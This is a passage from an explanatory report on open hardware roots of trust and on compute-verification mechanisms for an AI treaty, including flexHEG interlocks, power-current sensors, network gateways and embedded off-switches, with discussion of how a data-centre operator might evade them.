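The maintainers can fix the three firmware flaws with an update. Correcting the RTL helps only chips that haven't been made yet, although firmware can sometimes work around a hardware fault. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes an earlier case in which researchers found a potential leak in the controller for OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation. The researchers proposed a fix, and the OpenTitan team then issued a patch. A patch to a circuit changes only its source code, so any chip already built from the old source keeps the old circuit.

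Replacing a chip that is integrated into a processor means replacing the processor too, whereas a small separate chip would only be a nuisance to replace. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 GPUs, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Patching the firmware may not restore security if someone has already stolen a secret. The chip derives each boot stage's secret, the CDI, from its permanent UDS and a hash of the firmware. If a firmware flaw leaks only the CDI, patching that firmware changes the hash, so the chip derives a new CDI that the thief can't calculate. But if the UDS leaks, the thief can calculate the CDI for any firmware, including the patched version. The Verifier's only remedy then is to stop accepting that chip's signatures, which it can do only if it learns of the theft.

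Updates also raise a political problem, because somebody has to hold the key that signs them. Baker and colleagues worry that an untrusted designer could abuse this authority, and suggest a secure way to revoke keys. The Prover might also delay installing a patch that fixes a vulnerability it finds useful. Measured boot helps because it lets the Verifier see which version is running and reject attestations from an old one.

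In the MJOLNIR study, Caliptra's own experts disagreed about how seriously to take missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker already has some advantage, such as physical access. They agreed on 51% of the 56 findings that at least two of them judged, which was no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight than the other to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself. A cloud operator could reasonably take either view, but an owner attacking their own chip already has physical access, so a missing safeguard against it is a real weakness.

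### Who benefits from a public design

Defenders can use public code to find flaws before manufacture. Three root-of-trust projects already run a tool called MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it has scanned more than 800 of them in four months. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse the tool but think its benefits outweigh this risk, partly because attackers can already get general-purpose AI models to write exploits.

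But an attacker may still find bugs in a design after one clean scan. In five scans of the same Caliptra firmware with the same model, MJOLNIR reported 25 distinct issues, and 16 of them appeared in only one scan. A defender who scanned once and fixed every reported issue would still leave bugs for an attacker who scanned again, and the attacker may need only one. Openness seems to favour defenders until tape-out and to become more dangerous afterwards, when defenders can no longer correct the circuits. This is a good reason to publish a design early and search it for bugs for a long time before making millions of chips.

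In a comment on bunnie studios, a reader who had looked through the published RTL for Huang's Baochip-1x criticised its AES block, which came from Crossbar, the chip's main designer. The block uses a form of masking that researchers have known since 2005 to be vulnerable, because brief unintended signal changes in the circuit can reveal the data that masking is meant to hide. The reader recommended masking like OpenTitan's. Huang, who hadn't designed or reviewed the block, found the criticism plausible. He said he used "chaffing" in software instead, which hides the real encryption among dummy operations.

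Crossbar's chief executive answered criticism of the block in April (Davis, 2026, *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*). Davis agreed that stronger masking would be better in theory, but said no current application used the block and nobody had demonstrated an attack. Davis also estimated that switching a gate on this 22-nanometre chip takes about 300 times less energy than on the 250-nanometre chip in the research that critics cited, so any leak should be fainter.

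Davis concedes that enough measurements could overcome a faint signal, and a Prover with years of access could collect them. Chaffing may not be enough either. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Pseudo-Round Mechanism of XTS-AES Using CPA Attack* (2026) reports that a researcher defeated a broadly similar defence in another company's chip by learning to distinguish dummy operations from real ones. Still, publication let Crossbar's customers learn about a weak block and avoid it, whereas with a secret design they would have had to trust the vendor.

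Secrecy would be hard to rely on in a treaty, since neither side would accept a secret design from the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that the best approach may be to let the public vet some details of a verification system and keep others confidential, so that a cheat can't prepare for everything. Confidentiality seems easier to maintain for the Verifier's choice of tests than for a chip that the Prover has to allow inside its data centre.

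### Certificates

Customers who can't judge a chip themselves often rely on certificates. Huang says that big customers such as banks and governments won't buy security chips without them. Huang also complains that Common Criteria scoring penalises open designs. The complaint has some basis, since evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack partly by how much non-public knowledge of the design it requires.

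lowRISC is aiming for OpenTitan to reach AVA_VAN.5, the highest Common Criteria level for vulnerability analysis. Antmicro's *Nuvoton NPCR1 OpenTitan-based secure MCU in Renode* (September 2026) described Nuvoton's Earl Grey chip as "targeting" Common Criteria certification. It also listed a target of level 1 overall and level 3 for physical security, out of four levels, under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules.

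As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public certificate for the chip. Nuvoton has obtained an EU certificate for one of its more traditional security chips, according to ENISA's *NPCT7xx TPM2.0 rev 1.59* (2026). But the OpenTitan chip is new and certification takes time, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that openness is the cause. Part of the process is closed anyway, since Generation-NT's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* lists documentation for Common Criteria certification among the private materials that OpenTitan members receive.

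A security researcher told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because it is much easier to study and its makers tend to be more willing to change it. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that an open chip could score worse with certifiers and still get more scrutiny than a closed one. Certifiers have also missed serious flaws. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020 despite its high certification.

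For AI hardware, O'Gara and colleagues suggest requirements similar to FIPS levels 3 and 4, extended to cover side channels. A treaty standard could also stop counting a design's secrecy as protection, since both sides would already know the design.

### Inspecting a chip and then sealing it

Defences that block attackers can also block inspectors. Huang's infrared method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed and the user is free to look at it. The Baochip-1x has a protective mesh and glitch sensors but still allows this inspection. That may be a sensible compromise for someone guarding their own secrets. Under a treaty, however, an exposed back would give the Prover easier access for lasers and for measuring emitted light, and would save some of the preparation that Fraunhofer's team had to do.

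Inspecting the chips before sealing them would ease this conflict. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for the separate devices that would monitor AI chips. The Prover would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and oversee their manufacture and assembly. The Verifier would rely partly on tamper-evident enclosures and regularly inspect a random sample of them. With a root of trust, both sides could photograph the bare chips, destroy some for closer study and seal the rest together. The chips would generate their keys only after being sealed, so neither side could have copied the keys during the inspection.

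Both sides would then depend on the seal. A Prover who later suspected a hidden function couldn't look inside without appearing to cheat, so the treaty would need a procedure for opening devices jointly. The Verifier would have to visit often, because a seal that only shows damage would let someone use a stolen key until the next inspection. If inspectors came once a year, a training run of a few months could fit between two visits. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have long worked with host-country escorts, which might make frequent visits easier to accept.

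A seal that deletes the keys when someone breaks it would close this gap, but it usually needs power, even during shipping. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that need no battery because they derive a key from their own tiny manufacturing variations, so damaging the enclosure also destroys the key. The chip inside would still draw power from the Prover's supply, and the Prover could try to measure that power without touching the seal. Either the enclosure would have to block this leakage, or the chip's masking would have to withstand years of measurements.

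## Whether a separate security chip can constrain a GPU

Suppose both sides have established that a GPU's root of trust matches its published design and withstands attacks by the GPU's owner. The Verifier can then learn which firmware the GPU loaded when it started. But the same firmware can run a chatbot or train a new model, so the Verifier doesn't know what the GPU computed afterwards.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes systems that extend the record to the workload. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a list of the code and data that a machine loads for training. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm that a declared run happened as claimed. But the developer chooses when to use the logging software, and a run without it leaves no record. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot might remove this choice by permanently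 forcing chips to certify everything they run. The certifying software would still have to recognise models and data that the Prover had deliberately disguised, which they list as an open problem.

A security chip can constrain a GPU only if it has access to the GPU's data or controls something the GPU needs, such as its firmware, a licence, electricity or a network connection. Controlling start-up isn't enough. A discrete chip like OpenTitan could withhold the firmware from a GPU that failed a check, but once the GPU was running, the chip couldn't constrain it until the next restart.

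Researchers have proposed putting the check inside the GPU, beside it in a sealed casing, or outside it altogether. The table also includes off-switches that are spread across the GPU and check only whether it has permission to run.

| Arrangement | What it observes | What it can block | Whom both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block inside the GPU | Firmware at start-up, or the whole workload if it has much wider access | Start-up, or particular workloads if it has wider access | The GPU's designer and foundry |
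| Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | Data entering and leaving the GPU, and perhaps its memory | Data transfers, or all use of the GPU | The makers of the processor and enclosure, and to some extent the GPU's |
| Network taps and sensors | Traffic, electric current | Nothing directly, but inspectors can respond to an alarm | The makers of the devices, unless each side can check the other's |
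| Off-switches across the GPU | Whether the GPU has a valid licence | All use of the GPU | The GPU's designer and foundry, and whoever issues licences |

To compare them, imagine a company with a data centre of 100,000 GPUs. It declares that 5,000 of them answer chatbot users' questions, but for part of each day it trains an undeclared model on those 5,000.

### A block inside the GPU

Caliptra would correctly attest that the 5,000 GPUs had started with approved firmware, but it would not detect the training run. Detecting it would require a processor with much wider access.

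Nvidia's GPUs already contain a processor that might do the job of a separate security chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU has 10 to 40 small cores using the open RISC-V instruction set. Some of these form the GPU System Processor, which "has full access to everything in the GPU". With new firmware, it could perhaps log the programs that the GPU runs. But an open instruction set doesn't make the processor's design open. Nvidia would have to publish that design and sign the new firmware, and the Verifier would have to trust the proprietary circuits that supply the processor with information.

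A cheaper way to meter a GPU is to use its existing counters. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that Nvidia's H100 tracks its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Ansari considers this the weakest form of metering against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a check inside the chip gives the clearest view of what the chip is doing, since every other method has to infer it. But they give six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips. Two concern the industry's record. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies, and chip designers seldom bring in leading outside experts to attack their products or reserve a separate region of the chip for security. The other four are harder to change: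 security can slow the chip, the Verifier may not trust the supply chain, the Prover may control the building, and nobody can repair a hardware flaw after manufacture.

Caliptra would help with the industry's habits, because it is a dedicated block that outsiders can review. It would help much less with the other four problems. A workload check would also depend on parts of the GPU that Caliptra doesn't cover.

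### A guarantee processor beside the GPU

The flexHEG proposal moves the check into a separate guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for robust checks, this processor controls an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the GPU must pass through. This makes the company's training run much harder to hide, because GPUs training a model together must keep exchanging results.

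Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could count the basic arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), that go into a model. Each GPU restarts with an empty memory, and its interlock starts a counter at zero under a new ID. When the GPU sends data to another, its interlock attaches a list of every GPU that could have influenced the data, with a count for each. The receiving interlock merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for any GPU on both lists.

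Keeping a separate count for each GPU prevents double counting. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a single total, A's interlock would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, it gets the correct total of 3,000. The list for a million GPUs would take only about 30 megabytes.

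If the agreed limit were 10²⁶ operations, the interlocks could stop the run when the total reached it. The company might try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the half-trained model and bringing it back later as "new" data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding unexplained data outside the system for about three months. They estimate that someone stringing together runs to reach 10²⁷ operations would then need at least 30 months.

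The scheme assumes that the interlock has a count of the operations its own GPU has performed. It could get this count from the GPU's counters, the programs sent to the GPU or the GPU's power use. The first two require some trust in the GPU, and the third gives only an estimate. Petrie and Aarne's claim that an interlock can treat the GPU as a black box therefore seems truer of the data passing between GPUs than of the work inside each one.

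The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the GPU's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. If the processor rechecked a random 1/192 of the operations, it would have about a 95% chance of catching a GPU that falsified 574 of them, since 1 − (191/192)⁵⁷⁴ ≈ 0.95. These checks would show that the GPU had done the declared work, but they wouldn't rule out extra work, which the Verifier would have to find through the operation count, the timing or the power use.

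It would be hard to match even 1/192 of a Blackwell with today's open hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that open processors, including OpenTitan, perform far below AI chips. OpenTitan could probably handle secure boot, keys and signatures for a guarantee processor, but a larger processor would have to do the checking. Petrie and Aarne mention OpenTitan as a possible foundation and estimate that designing the full processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

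Petrie and Aarne think the easiest place for an outside developer to put the interlock is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a GPU to the wider cluster. Amazon already makes its own NICs. A modern NIC carries up to 100 gigabytes per second, whereas an H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary connection, and about 3,000 with its own memory. A NIC could therefore monitor the training run's traffic between groups of GPUs, but not the traffic within a group. It could read the GPU's memory directly to get the missing information, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings.

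The interlock depends on the secure enclosure, because an owner who could open the enclosure might wire around the interlock. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without letting tools in. An enclosure for a whole rack is easier to design than one for a single GPU, but it contains more parts that can fail, and ideally nobody would open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in some spare GPUs. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

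### Taps and sensors outside the GPU

Baker and colleagues make a good case for keeping the checking hardware fully separate. Inspectors could add it to chips already in use. Its designers could keep it simple and put security ahead of speed, and the Verifier could get it from a supply chain it trusts. Replacing a flawed device would also cost far less than replacing the GPU. Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but that figure is dated because it starts from an estimate of Nvidia's shipments in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At the same price, replacing them all would cost about $606 billion.

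Some experimental evidence now supports using sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was answering prompts and sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Similar sensors might detect the company's training run almost as soon as it started.

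At a rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours, though, 5,000 GPUs would produce about 570 an hour. The Verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large run would set off thousands of sensors, but Kimpson tested only one GPU and a small model. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool it. Kimpson reports that a different detector, which Rahman and Tajdari trained on labelled examples, was 98% accurate overall but detected only 43% of one kind of disguised training that wasn't in those examples.

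The reference recording is another weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the declared work, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal and silently miss it later. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted reference. The experiment also counted all training as forbidden. If the company had permission to train some models, the Verifier would have to tell one training run from another, which is probably much harder.

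Network taps could reveal more about the content of the work. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping encrypted traffic is useless unless the Prover shares the keys. Capturing all traffic between GPUs would require changes to proprietary hardware such as NVLink. Taps between servers are easier to add but capture less. At 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples, and nobody yet has a reliable way to reconstruct everything a cluster did from such samples.

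*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) avoids much of this by tapping only the links between the data centre and the outside world. A gateway hashes all traffic on those links and sends the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data. The Verifier can later pick a hash and require the Prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The gateway would sit where the data centre has already decrypted the traffic. If the data had another layer of encryption, the Prover would save the keys for later checks.

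In this design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter sends each party a copy of the light in the optical fibre, so the Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives correct hashes and nothing more. This matters for the case for open silicon because a verification system built this way would not need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues say that transparent chip designs would add protection, but their system doesn't rely on them.

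The gateway is meant to stop the company from secretly moving the model, or anything else the training run produced, out of the building. It wouldn't stop the company from training the model. The design also assumes that someone guards against hidden cables, radios and people carrying out drives.

All these outside methods have a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think the methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. In the example, an error of 5% across the data centre could hide all 5,000 GPUs.

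### Cutting the network or the power

Simple equipment outside the GPU can limit what it does, while taps and sensors only raise an alarm. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing GPUs into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the far larger updates that GPUs exchange during ordinary training. The company's 5,000 GPUs would become about 40 groups that could hardly work together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

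Limiting communication between GPUs may not work for long. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using methods that need little communication. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a treaty would have to account for improvements in these methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting power to the whole facility as a last resort. This doesn't require trusting any chip, but it also stops permitted work, and inspectors would need to know where all the GPUs were.

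### Off-switches spread across the GPU

A single security processor gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes thousands of small security blocks scattered across the GPU, each controlling a circuit that the GPU can't work without. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which every operation reduces. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuit.

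Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. To unlock the GPU, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. Stealing keys from the GPU wouldn't help, because the main version of the block stores only a public key for checking signatures.

The blocks check for permission but do not detect what the GPU is running. The company's 5,000 GPUs would have valid licences for the chatbot, and the same licences would allow the secret training run. These off-switches would become useful only after a sensor, a guarantee processor or an informant had revealed the run and the authority had stopped issuing licences. They might work well with outside sensors, which can detect a violation but not stop it. They would also have to be built into the GPU from the start, using the advanced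 manufacturing processes that make it hardest for inspectors to check a chip against its design.

### What exists today and what Nvidia thinks

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspections and coarse power monitoring are in the top category. The third category, "requires R&D", includes on-chip metering, flexHEG, embedded off-switches, and attestation of AI workloads at the standard a treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

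Other researchers have been more optimistic. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne outlined a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million and hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They mention an existing prototype that measures power use. As of early December 2026, however, nobody seems to have built the embedded off-switches or a complete flexHEG with an interlock and enclosure. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built their gateway either, though they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

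Much of the other work on secure AI hardware has different aims. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a project to build a prototype GPU from commercial technology and protect it against outside interference and data theft. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* calls for a prototype that works out a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers messages from known servers. The location could reveal smuggling, but not what the chip computes.

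The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that handle protected models to run only authorised, signed code, and for hardware that keeps those models safe even under physical attack. These requirements are meant to protect a developer's models from theft. The same mechanism could constrain the developer if a treaty body had to approve the signatures, but that would be a very different political arrangement.

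Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in controls. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over concerns that its H20 chips could allow remote tracking and shutdown. Nvidia denied this, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*). According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company prefers software features that users control.

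This is a strong argument against a secret switch controlled by one party. It is weaker against flexHEG, whose design would be public and whose rules could require approval from several governments. But a flaw in a compulsory off-switch could let an attacker disable many GPUs at once, and publishing the design wouldn't remove that risk. Nvidia's view matters most for controls inside the GPU, which nobody can add without Nvidia's help. A current sensor like Kimpson's needs access only to the power cable.
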